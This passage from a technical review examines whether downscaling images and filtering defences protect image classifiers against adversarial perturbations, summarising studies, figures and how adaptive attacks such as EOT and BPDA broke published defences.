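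An operator can interpret label changes better by recording how often shrinking changes the label of clean pictures in each class. Suppose the label changes at 56 pixels for 2% of clean pictures labelled "trolleybus" and 40% of those labelled "vulture", and for 88% of attacked pictures with either label. A change then multiplies the odds of an attack by 44 for the trolleybus (0.88/0.02) but only by 2.2 for the vulture (0.88/0.40). The new label also helps distinguish attacks from lost detail. A change from "vulture" to "bald eagle" is a typical low-resolution confusion, but one from "desktop computer" to "tabby cat" is hard to explain that way.

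An attacker could exploit both refinements, because the operator looks up the label the classifier gave at full size, and in an attacked picture the attacker has chosen that label. An attacker who makes the classifier label a bald eagle as a vulture produces the change that the operator has learned to ignore.

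## Whether low-resolution classifiers are harder to attack

If an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget knows that images are downscaled by averaging before classification, the downscaling protects against the attack only if low-resolution classifiers are harder to fool. Two theories predict that they are. One attributes adversarial vulnerability to the networks' sensitivity, which adds up over all the input pixels, and the other to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces.

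### Sensitivity that adds up over the inputs

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, begin with a single artificial neuron that multiplies each of d input values by a weight and adds up the results. Before training, the weights are random numbers with a variance of about 1/d, which keeps the output at a similar size however many inputs there are. A typical weight is then about 1/√d. An attacker who changes each value by ε, matching the sign of every change to the sign of its weight, moves the output by about

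d · ε · (1/√d) = ε√d.

The number of values in an image, d, grows with the square of its side length, so √d grows in proportion to the side. By this argument, an untrained network for 224-pixel images is four times as sensitive as one for 56-pixel images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same growth for many designs of deep network with random, independent weights.

That assumption fails once a network has learned from photographs, so they also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained similar networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. The summed gradient on test images still grew in proportion to √d, and the networks for larger images were easier to fool, although clean accuracy was the same at every size. Since copying pixels adds no information, the extra vulnerability came from the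 networks, not the images.

Adversarial training weakened the effect, and strong enough training removed it, but by then accuracy on clean images had begun to fall. The perturbations in these tests were also tiny, at most 0.08% of the pixel range, or about a fifth of one level on the 0–255 scale.

The theory also suggests that averaging might help, because a layer that averages *a* values gives each one a fixed weight of 1/*a*, which is smaller than the typical random weight of 1/√*a*. In tests on CIFAR-10, networks with averaging layers were harder to fool than networks that reduced resolution by skipping positions or keeping only the largest value, though the benefit was smaller than the theory predicted.

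### A bound from geometry

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* treats an image with n values between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube, which a classifier divides into regions, one for each class. When n is large, most of the volume of any region that fills up to half the cube lies close to its boundary. Take a random image from a class whose region is no larger than that. The probability that the classifier mislabels it, or that a perturbation of Euclidean length ε or less can change its label, is at least

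1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε).

The exponent includes a correction from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). U is the highest density of the class's images anywhere in the cube. If those images were spread evenly over the whole cube, U would be 1, and a perturbation of length 1 would be enough for at least 99.3% of images at any resolution. A perturbation of that length changes a typical value by 2.6 levels in a 56 × 56 colour image, but by only 0.66 levels in a 224 × 224 one.

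Real images are far from evenly spread. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so photographs occupy a tiny part of the cube and U is enormous. One of the paper's experiments shows how much the type of image matters. It compared handwritten digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels (3,136 values) with CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 values), with ten classes in each set. The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training, probably because they vary much more.

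Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how concentrated real classes are. For each class in three image collections, they enclosed all the images in a box aligned with the class's principal components and computed the box's volume, which they wrote as exp(−λn). U is then at least exp(λn), and the guarantee applies only if the mean squared change to the pixel values exceeds roughly λ/π.

For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 pixels a side and 2.91 at 96. The mean squared change would have to exceed about 0.25 at the smaller size, which means moving a typical value by half its range, and about 0.93 at the larger size, which means moving it by nearly its full range. The attacks in the same study needed a mean squared change of less than 0.001.

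These estimates of λ are rough. The method needs more images than each image has values, so the researchers generated at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping or otherwise altering the originals. A 96-pixel colour image has 27,648 values, which is close to the number of images, so the box is probably too thin in many directions and λ too high. At 32 pixels there were about ten images per value, but λ was still hundreds of times too large for the theorem to apply.

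This removes the proof that adversarial examples must exist, but it doesn't show that a robust classifier is possible. A robust classifier also requires the classes to be far enough apart, and nobody knows how to measure that distance for real photographs.

### The 2026 study of 192 networks

With the theory inconclusive, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues turned to experiments. They used three collections:

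- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures made by ten AI image generators, and the task is to name the generator.

Every image was shrunk to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side with bilinear interpolation. Four kinds of network were trained at each size: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a small classifier on top of CLIP. Each kind had four versions, with no defence, JPEG compression, a learned denoiser or adversarial training. This gave 64 networks for each of the three image collections, or 192 in all, each trained and tested at a single size.

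The attack took small gradient steps until the label changed, which kept each image's perturbation close to the smallest that would work. The researchers then recorded the mean squared error (MSE) that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this threshold in millionths, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Collection and network | 64 pixels | 128 | 256 | 400 |
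|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-30, ResNet-50, no defence | 13.5 | 4.86 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Food-30, ResNet-50, adversarial training | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 |
| VegSeed, most robust network at each size | 667 | 100 | 73.6 | 43.2 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50, no defence | 6.93 | 1.92 | 0.082 | 0.053 |
| ResynthDB, most robust network at each size | 71.1 | 37.5 | 6.48 | 3.08 |

Attacks became easier as resolution rose. For the most robust networks, the threshold fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and 23 on ResynthDB. In the full results for Food-30 and ResynthDB, the threshold rose in only two of 96 steps from one size to the next, both with MobileNet on ResynthDB. MobileNet's threshold rose from 0.0810 to 0.0812 between 256 and 400 pixels without a defense, and from 18.3 to 19.9 between 64 and 128 pixels with JPEG compression.

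The effect was strongest on ResynthDB. The researchers suggest that networks have to rely on weaker cues there. Traces of an image generator may well be fine patterns that a small perturbation can alter.

The number of inputs cannot be the whole explanation. The CLIP-based classifier resizes every picture to 224 pixels a side, so the network receives the same number of values in all four cases, but its threshold on Food-30 still fell from 3.99 to 0.61 millionths. Sharper pictures may lead the classifier to rely on finer features, which smaller perturbations can disturb.

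Resolution also mattered less than adversarial training. For ResNet-50 on Food-30 at 400 pixels, adversarial training raised the threshold 33-fold, while using 64-pixel images without it raised the threshold about 8-fold. The undefended network at 64 pixels was still fooled by a typical change of less than one level per value, far below the standard limit of 8. The thresholds also exclude images that a network misclassified before any attack, which were generally more common at low resolution. A high-resolution network could therefore still label more images correctly overall under very small perturbations.

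Attackers needed a larger perturbation to produce a particular wrong label than to produce any wrong label. For the most robust networks on Food-30, the average threshold for a particular label was 3.6 times as high at 64 pixels and 2.6 times as high at 400. On ResynthDB, the ratio rose from 2.3 at 128 pixels to 3.9 at 400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that this difference disappears as the number of dimensions grows, but the proof again assumes that U stays bounded.

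### How the unit changes the answer

If an attacker changes every pixel value by the same amount, the ℓ∞ norm and the mean squared error of the change are the same at any resolution, but its Euclidean norm grows in proportion to the image's side length. Changing the resolution can therefore make a network easier to fool by one measure and harder by another.

For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on Food-30, the perturbation had a lower mean squared error (MSE) at 400 pixels than at 64, but a greater Euclidean length. For a colour image with side s, the Euclidean length is √(3s² × MSE), which gives √(12,288 × 0.000316) ≈ 2.0 at 64 pixels and √(480,000 × 0.0000568) ≈ 5.2 at 400.

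| Side (pixels) | MSE (millionths) | Typical change per value (levels of 255) | Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 316 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 128 | 149 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 256 | 86.5 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| 400 | 56.8 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

As resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels, the MSE needed to fool the network fell by a factor of 5.6, while the length of the perturbation needed rose by a factor of 2.6. Measured by length, the high-resolution network is therefore more robust, as it is in all 16 set-ups on Food-30. On ResynthDB, eight set-ups needed a longer perturbation at 400 pixels than at 64, one needed about the same, and seven needed a shorter one, which made them easier to fool by both measures.

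An ℓ∞ comparison would need new attacks, because these attacks did not limit the largest change to any single value or how the changes were spread over the image. The closest substitute is the typical change per value.

Finding out whether shrinking helps requires expressing both thresholds as changes to the same full-size picture. With block averaging, the attacker's perturbation becomes longer in proportion to the downscaling factor, so its MSE stays the same. Shrinking 400-pixel pictures to 64 pixels would therefore preserve the small network's threshold of 316 millionths, compared with 56.8 millionths for the network that sees the whole picture.

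A resize that reads only four source pixels for each new one would instead make the system easier to attack under a Euclidean budget. The attacker would need a perturbation at most twice as long as one that works on the small image, or about 3.9, compared with 5.2 against the 400-pixel network.

The training procedure may also have favoured low resolution. During adversarial training, the attack took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If each step had a fixed Euclidean length, as is usual for this attack, no training perturbation was longer than 2.0. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly, changes each value by 4.6 levels at 64 pixels but only 0.7 at 400, so the high-resolution networks were trained against much weaker changes. This may explain part of the decline in the adversarially trained networks, but it cannot explain the decline in the undefended ones.

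### Adversarial training at higher resolution

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested whether a defender should shrink real high-resolution images before adversarial training. They trained networks on about 80,000 ImageNet pictures in 12 classes, using both the 256-pixel-square originals and smaller copies. Vulnerability again grew with image size, but adversarial training on the originals gave a better combination of clean accuracy and robustness than the same training on the smaller copies. This is direct evidence against shrinking images when a defender can use adversarial training, although the perturbation budget was very small, which makes it weaker evidence for a budget of 8/255.

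The result is compatible with the 2026 figures. A high-resolution network starts with higher clean accuracy, so the defender can give up more of it for robustness. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead used the same training settings at every size and left clean accuracy out of their threshold.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained networks on attacked 224-pixel images with a budget of 4/255, then varied only the size of the test images. Every network was most robust at 256 or 288 pixels. The figures below are for one of the largest, a ConvNeXt-B with a modified first stage, under AutoAttack.

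| Test size (pixels) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy at 4/255 (%) | Robust accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 74.1 | 53.0 | 29.5 |
| 224 | 75.9 | 56.1 | 30.4 |
| 256 | 76.9 | 57.3 | 31.0 |
| 288 | 77.7 | 57.2 | 29.8 |
| 320 | 77.2 | 56.6 | 27.9 |

Singh and colleagues were surprised that accuracy under attack rose with image resolution, because a fixed ℓ∞ budget gives the attacker more values to change in a larger image. Most of the gain seems to come from better recognition of clean images. With a budget of 4/255, the share of correctly classified images that survived the attack was 73.9% at 224 pixels, 74.5% at 256 and 73.3% at 320. With a budget of 8/255, that share fell from 40.1% at 224 pixels to 36.1% at 320, so the attacker's advantage from having more values to change began to outweigh the better recognition.

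These networks had never trained at 192 pixels, so their lower scores at that size don't show that low-resolution classifiers are weaker. Touvron and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50, also trained at 224 pixels, did slightly better on larger test images too. The robustness experiment does show that a moderate increase in resolution need not reduce robust accuracy.

### Randomised smoothing and image size

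Instead of measuring robust accuracy against particular attacks, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give a guarantee that covers every perturbation up to a certain Euclidean length. Their method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most frequent label. If the classifier gives the top label with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, no perturbation shorter than

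R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.53. In practice one has to estimate the probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with very high probability and not with certainty.

The formula for R doesn't include the number of pixels. The same R allows less change per value in a larger image, but Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can take more noise before their content becomes unrecognisable, and more noise gives a larger R.

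Suppose a smoothed classifier of 56-pixel images copes with noise of strength σ. If a 224-pixel image has noise of strength 4σ, averaging it in blocks of 4 × 4 pixels gives a 56-pixel image with noise of strength σ. The classifier then gives each label with the same probability as before, and the guaranteed radius R is four times as large. Since the large image has 16 times as many values, the guaranteed root-mean-square change per value is the same. Higher resolution therefore need not make a smoothed classifier less robust, and it may make it more robust if the classifier can use detail that averaging would discard.

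The guarantees are modest. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images as correctly classified for perturbations of length up to 0.5, 37% up to 1.0 and 12% up to 3.0. Clean accuracy was 67% at the noise level that worked best for a length of 0.5, but 44% at the level that worked best for 3.0.

### Attacks before and after shrinking

When a classifier labels a shrunken attacked image correctly, the shrinking may have damaged the perturbation, or the low-resolution classifier may be harder to fool. Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2024), in *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems*, ran an experiment that helps to separate these explanations. They first attacked 224-pixel ImageNet photographs and then shrank them. They also tried shrinking the photographs before attacking them, so that nothing weakened the perturbation afterwards.

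One study compared an ordinary ResNet-50, trained at 224 pixels, with GFNet, a system that imitates eye movements. GFNet first looks at a shrunken copy of the whole picture and then at a series of small crops. Its networks were trained on inputs of 96 or 128 pixels. The table gives accuracy under an attack computed on another network, ResNet-34, with a budget of 8/255.

| Network and image side | Clean images (%) | Attack, then shrinking (%) | Shrinking, then attack (%) |
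|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 96 pixels | 52.4 | 46.0 | 13.2 |
| ResNet-50, 128 pixels | 64.4 | 54.1 | 19.6 |
| GFNet, 96 pixels | 75.9 | 57.8 | 34.4 |
| GFNet, 128 pixels | 76.7 | 55.5 | 36.2 |

At 96 pixels, the attack lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 6 points when applied before downscaling and by 39 points when applied after. The difference was larger when the attack used ResNet-50's own gradients. That attack reduced accuracy to 0% at 224 pixels. Downscaling the attacked images to 96 pixels raised accuracy to 46.0%, but attacking the 96-pixel images directly reduced it to 0.3%. Practically all of the recovery came from damage to the perturbation, and the network was about as easy to fool at 96 pixels as at 224.

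That result is for a network working at an image size it wasn't trained on. GFNet was trained on small inputs, and in the last column it kept 45% of its clean accuracy at 96 pixels, compared with 25% for ResNet-50. This could mean that training at low resolution makes a classifier harder to fool. But the attacks were computed on ResNets, which are more like ResNet-50 than like a system that combines several glimpses, so they may have transferred better to ResNet-50. The two GFNets also don't rank consistently by resolution. The 128-pixel version did slightly better under attacks from ResNet-34, but the 96-pixel version did better under attacks from ResNet-50 (18.0% versus 12.1%). Mukherjee and colleagues never computed an attack on GFNet itself, so its accuracy against an attacker who has its gradients is unknown.

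## How filtering defences fared against attackers who knew them

Researchers who propose a defence often test it only against attacks designed for the undefended classifier. Other researchers later tested the best-known filters against attackers who knew about them, and most of the defences lost nearly all the accuracy originally measured.

### Feature squeezing

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) used filters to detect attacks instead of undoing them. The system classifies the original image and several filtered copies, then scores each copy by adding up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and the original's. The score runs from 0, when the probabilities are identical, to 2, when the classifier is certain of one class for the original and another for the copy. If the classifier gives an image a 95% probability of being a ship and 5% of being a cat, but gives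 the smoothed copy 10% and 90%, the score is 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.7. The system rejects the image if the highest score exceeds a threshold.

Xu and colleagues used three filters for CIFAR-10. One rounds each colour value to 5 bits, one takes the median over 2 × 2 pixels, and one averages similar patches from a wider area. They set the threshold using only clean images, so that at most 5% of them exceeded it. The threshold was 1.14 for CIFAR-10 and 1.21 for ImageNet. It was only 0.0029 for handwritten digits, because rounding a digit to black and white hardly changes the prediction.

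Against attackers who did not know about the filters, the detector caught 98.2% of successful attacks on digits, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet. It also rejected 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3% of clean images on the same datasets. Detection varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught every Carlini–Wagner attack that minimised the Euclidean length of the perturbation, but only 21% of single-step attacks. Xu and colleagues suspected that the cruder attacks escaped detection because their perturbations were larger.

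Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, confirmed that an attacker could get past the detector without knowing anything about it. The Carlini–Wagner attack has a confidence setting, which sets how far the wrong class must lead in the network's raw scores. At a setting of 10, the attack evaded the CIFAR-10 detector on 32% of images, with an average perturbation length of 0.27. At 50 it succeeded on 96% with a length of 1.42, and at 70 on all of them with a length of 2.83. These lengths correspond to typical changes of about 1, 7 and 13 levels per value, so evasion without knowledge of the filters required fairly large perturbations.

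#### The attack on both predictions

An attacker who knows how the detector works can evade it. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) looked for images that the classifier would give the same wrong label before and after filtering. They optimised each image using gradients from two copies of the network at once, one given the unfiltered image and the other the smoothed version. Rounding gives no useful gradient, so they left the rounded version out of the gradient calculation and checked after each step whether the current image passed the detector. The attack succeeded on every digit and CIFAR-10 photograph they tried.

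Without a defence, the average perturbation on CIFAR-10 had a length of 0.214. The median filter alone did not raise that figure (0.205). Rounding to 3 bits raised it to 0.945, and evading the detector that combined both filters took a length of 0.601, or just under 3 levels per value. The attacked images scored 0.168 on average, lower than the 0.225 of clean images, so a stricter threshold would have rejected many clean images before it caught the attacks.

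The attack needed a shorter perturbation to beat the combined detector than to beat rounding alone. This is odd, because an image that passes the combined detector will normally still be misclassified after rounding. Shorter perturbations that beat rounding must have existed, and the search probably missed them, so the published lengths are upper limits on what an attacker needs.

He and colleagues also combined three unrelated detectors, rejecting any image that at least one of them flagged. The perturbation length needed to evade detection rose only from 0.11 to 0.18. Perturbations made to evade one detector often evaded another, in one pairing 96% of the time, which helps explain why adding detectors helped so little.

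#### The reply from Xu and colleagues

Warren He and colleagues had attacked an early version of the detector, which used a threshold of 0.3076. Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on their digit classifier with the detector's threshold set to 0.0029. It succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong label counted, and on 44% or 24% when the attacker wanted a particular one. Many of the successful images were hard to read, because the largest pixel change in each image averaged 0.79 of the full range. When Xu and colleagues limited every change to 0.3 of the range, which is common for digits, the success rate fell to 1%.

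That 1% is too favourable to the detector, since an attack that searched within the limit from the start might have found perturbations that evade the detector. Some of the protection is probably real, though. Rounding to black and white uses a cutoff of 0.5, so a change of 0.3 cannot flip a pixel darker than 0.2 or brighter than 0.8. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are that dark or that bright, so the attacker can flip only those at the grey edges of the strokes. Photographs have pixel values across the whole range, including near the cutoffs, but Xu and colleagues did not run the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

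They also warned against using rounding alone. An attacker can set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, which looks like plain grey to a person, and rounding then turns the image into any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses. The detector would catch this because the classifier also runs on the grey image.

Xu and colleagues then varied the cutoff at random, which lowered the attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. An attacker who optimised over three cutoffs at once raised it again to 46.5%, but with still larger changes to the image. Randomness made the attack harder but did not stop it, and the same happened with other defences on a larger scale.

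### Random resizing and padding

The defence in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* resizes a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-pixel-wide frame filled with zeros. An image r pixels wide has (331 − r + 1)² possible positions, which gives 12,528 patterns across all sizes. The classifier needs no retraining. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the method scored 0.924 and came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition. Adversarial training alone scored 0.773.

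The defence's inventors tested it on 5,000 ImageNet photographs that the undefended networks all classified correctly. Inception-v3 behind the random layers classified 97.3% of the clean photographs correctly, and 96.9% after a Carlini–Wagner attack that ignored the layers. Its accuracy was only 52.4% against the crude single-step attack when each pixel value could change by up to 10 levels. The Carlini–Wagner attack, like DeepFool, pushes an image only just across the class boundary, which probably explains much of the high accuracy against it.

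The inventors also tested the defence against attackers who knew about the layers and optimised over a small, fixed set of patterns. The strongest of these attacks left accuracy at 32.8%. The inventors considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns "computationally impossible".

Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attack did not have to cover all the patterns. Using EOT with fresh random patterns at every step and a budget of 8/255, they made the classifier give a randomly chosen wrong label for every photograph. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs. They thought the earlier attack had failed because it fitted its perturbations to the fixed set. The patterns are very similar, since the image grows by at most a tenth and many positions differ by a single pixel. A perturbation that works on enough random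 patterns is therefore likely to work on the others.

### The five transformations of 2017

Guo and colleagues expected total variation minimisation and image quilting to resist informed attackers. Athalye and colleagues first reproduced their finding that the strongest defences kept over 60% accuracy against attackers unaware of the transformations, when the perturbation's Euclidean norm was 1% of the image's.

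"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" used expectation over transformation (EOT) against cropping and rescaling, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) against JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, and both methods together against quilting and total variation minimisation. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest defence, and the attack produced the chosen wrong label every time.

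The study gives two conflicting figures for the root-mean-square size of these perturbations, 0.05 in the main text and 0.005 in the summary of results. Only the smaller figure can match a perturbation whose length is 1% of the image's, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so 1% of an image's root-mean-square value is at most 0.01. At that size, the attack changed a typical pixel value by little more than one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

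After corresponding with the inventors of quilting, Athalye and colleagues noted that it may hold up better if the attacker doesn't know the details. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that, at 4/255, EOT defeated all the transformations tested except cropping and rescaling. The two papers used different networks, and a failed attack is in any case weaker evidence than a successful one. Athalye and colleagues ran their attacks for up to 10,000 steps where necessary.

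Athalye and colleagues surveyed nine defences, including these two. All nine came from papers accepted at a single 2018 conference, and claimed robustness to fully informed attackers but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the team broke six of those completely and one partly.

### A barrage of random transformations

In 2019 Raff and colleagues greatly increased the randomness. Their defence, Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), applies randomly chosen image operations in random order and at random strengths. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, colour changes and denoising among them. Raff and colleagues reported robust accuracy 24 times that of earlier defences. They also tested BaRT against an attack that combined EOT with BPDA, so it appeared to have passed an adaptive evaluation.

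Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, found that the original attack on BaRT had been too weak. They rebuilt BaRT and tested it on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Accuracy was 88.1% on clean images. It fell to 52.3% under the original method, which trains a small neural network to imitate each transformation and takes gradients from those networks. Computing gradients as if every transformation left the image unchanged was simpler and made the attack stronger, reducing accuracy to 36.5%. Using exact gradients where they existed and approximations elsewhere reduced it to 25.2%.

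The design of the imitating networks explains part of the failure. Each output pixel could depend only on input pixels within 11 positions of it, while a random crop of a 224-pixel image can move content much further. Errors also accumulated because the gradient passed through several of these networks in a row.

Sitawarin and colleagues then tried to build the best defence of this kind, drawing on 33 transformations and using an automatic search to tune their strengths. On Imagenette, the tuned defence kept 70.8% accuracy against an ordinary EOT attack and 85.5% against AutoAttack combined with EOT, close to its clean accuracy of 89.0%. But a new attack with a different loss and a better optimiser reduced accuracy to 6.3%. AutoAttack had also overestimated the robustness of the multi-resolution ensemble. It is a good standard test for fixed networks, but a high score on it is weak evidence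 of robustness when the defence is random.

### Why randomness gives so little

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues concluded in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that most random filters lack enough randomness to withstand even standard attacks such as projected gradient descent. They also found a trade-off between a classifier's robustness and its invariance, which is how consistently it labels different random versions of an image.

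The trade-off follows from what an operator wants on clean images. Suppose the classifier h gives the same answer for every random transformation t, on attacked images as well as clean ones. Then

h(t(x + δ)) = h(x + δ)

for every t, and a perturbation δ that fools the bare classifier fools the defended one too. If the answers vary instead, some random versions of a clean image receive the wrong label. The usual remedy is to train the classifier on transformed images. That makes the answers more consistent, but it also makes a perturbation computed for one random choice more likely to work for the next.

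An operator can also average the classifier's outputs over many transformations, which gives a combined classifier

F(x) = E[h(t(x))].

*Stochastic Security* (2020) points out that even when a defence transforms images at random, its expected output is deterministic, so an attacker can estimate the gradient of that output with expectation over transformation (EOT). *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes from a series of broken defences that adding randomness rarely helps unless it is a principled part of the design.

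In a presentation of the work, Gao notes that random filters hinder attackers who can see only a model's outputs. Gao also suggests designs in which success against one random choice would not carry over to another, such as ones that classify independent patches of the image.

### Which defences kept some robustness

Borji (2026) compared two filters with adversarial training on CIFAR-10, measuring ordinary robust accuracy under projected gradient descent. The paper, *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, mainly studies large perturbations that leave a classifier's answer unchanged. Its clean accuracy figures, like those for random resizing on ImageNet, cover only images that the undefended network classified correctly.

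The table lists the main results, and its fourth column covers attacks that either ignored the defence or handled it poorly. For feature squeezing, the figures are shares of images accepted or detected, and the adaptive test used the early version of the detector. PixelDefend is a filter that rebuilds each image with a generative model.

| Defence | Images and budget | Clean (%) | Unaware or weaker attack (%) | Adaptive attack (%) | Adaptive test by |
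|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10, no fixed limit | 95.1 accepted | 84.5 detected | 0 detected | He and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 8/255 | 97.3 | 96.9 | 0 | Athalye and colleagues |
| Strongest of the five 2017 transformations | ImageNet, 1% of image length | 65–70 | over 60 | 0 | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95 (without the filter) | 46 | 9 | Athalye and colleagues |
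| BaRT | Imagenette, 16/255 | 88.1 | 52.3 | 25.2 | Sitawarin and colleagues |
| Tuned random transformations | Imagenette, 16/255 | 89.0 | 70.8 | 6.3 | Sitawarin and colleagues |
| Tuned random transformations | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 81.1 | 33.8 | 29.9 | Sitawarin and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | CIFAR-10 | 85 | – | 0 | Borji |
| JPEG, quality 40 | CIFAR-10 | 78 | – | 11 | Borji |
| Adversarial training, no filter | CIFAR-10 | 74 | – | 45 | Borji |
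| Adversarial training, no filter | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | – | – | 47 | Athalye and colleagues |

Adversarial training has the best record in the table. Athalye and colleagues attacked it with the same methods and could not lower the accuracy its inventors claimed. The 11% for JPEG probably overstates its protection, since Räber and colleagues reduced accuracy with JPEG to 0.24% on ImageNet. The 25.2% for BaRT may also be too high, because Sitawarin and colleagues measured it before they introduced their stronger attack, which damaged the tuned defence far more than ordinary EOT did.

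The 29.9% accuracy of random transformations on CIFAR-10 is harder to dismiss, because the defence used no adversarial training and this was its accuracy under the strongest attack in the study. It is still well below the 47% for adversarial training at the same budget, and a better attack could lower it.

#### Filters combined with adversarial training

When a filter combined with adversarial training keeps some robustness, the training alone may account for some or all of it. Athalye and colleagues tested this for PixelDefend and found that adding it to an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust.

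Combining two defences can even work less well than using the better one alone. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, much like the column in a thermometer, which hides the gradient. Its inventors trained a network on attacked images encoded this way and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Because the encoding hid the gradient, the attack used in training had produced only weak examples for the network to learn from.

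Sitawarin and colleagues had the same difficulty with random transformations. They used their new attack for adversarial training and reported a large gain in robustness, but on Imagenette the attack was still too weak to produce useful training examples. The results on CIFAR-10 were more promising, though still worse than those of ordinary adversarial training without random transformations.

Xu and colleagues had reported much better results from combining defences. On digits with a perturbation budget of 0.4 of the pixel range, accuracy was 14.8% with adversarial training alone, 87.6% with rounding to black and white alone, and 94.2% with both. These attacks did not take the rounding into account. As with the adaptive attack on digits, part of the benefit may be real because the images have almost no grey pixels, but how much cannot be determined from these figures.

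### What a credible test requires

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, so a test cannot prove that a defence is robust. It can refute a claim of robustness, however, which makes a false claim much less likely to go undetected.

The tester has to attack the filter and the classifier as one system, using exact gradients wherever they exist. BaRT is an example of how approximating the gradients can go wrong. A tester who trains a model to approximate the filter should first check that attacks using it succeed more often than attacks that treat the filter as changing nothing. If they don't, the attack is too weak to support any conclusion.

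For a random filter, the tester also has to average over enough random choices. *DRIFT* reports that a random defence's robust accuracy fell at every perturbation budget as the attacker averaged 5, 10 and then 20 samples per step. Between 5 and 20 samples, it dropped by 5.8 points at 1/255 and by about 19 points at budgets from 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, 6.3 points of that drop came between 10 and 20 samples, so 20 were probably not enough. The tester should keep adding samples until accuracy stops falling.

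#### Signs that an attack has failed

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of gradient masking:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails to reach 100% success.
- Random guessing within the budget, with 100,000 tries or more, finds perturbations that the gradient attack missed.
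- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

In every case except the unlimited attack, a stronger attacker does worse than a weaker one. More steps and a larger budget only give the attacker more options, so they should never help the defender.

In the unlimited attack, a budget of 128/255 is enough to turn every photograph into the same plain grey image. The classifier then cannot distinguish the photographs, so its accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, cannot exceed 10%. If an attack with that budget leaves accuracy at 30%, it has missed perturbations that exist.

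A defence can pass all five checks and still depend on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues said that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers still began to treat the list as sufficient, especially for defences that add random noise inside the network.

#### Counting successes and measuring the perturbation

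Different attacks may succeed on different images, so a tester should record the worst result for each image. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 6 out of ten and another succeeds on images 5 to 10. Each attack alone leaves 40% accuracy, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on all ten images.

Evaluating a random defence also requires a rule for when an attack has succeeded. If a single wrong answer is enough, a defence that is usually right will look worse than it is. *Stochastic Security* recommends averaging the outputs over enough samples to approximate F before counting an attack as successful. Athalye and colleagues favoured the defender even more by requiring ten wrong answers out of ten.

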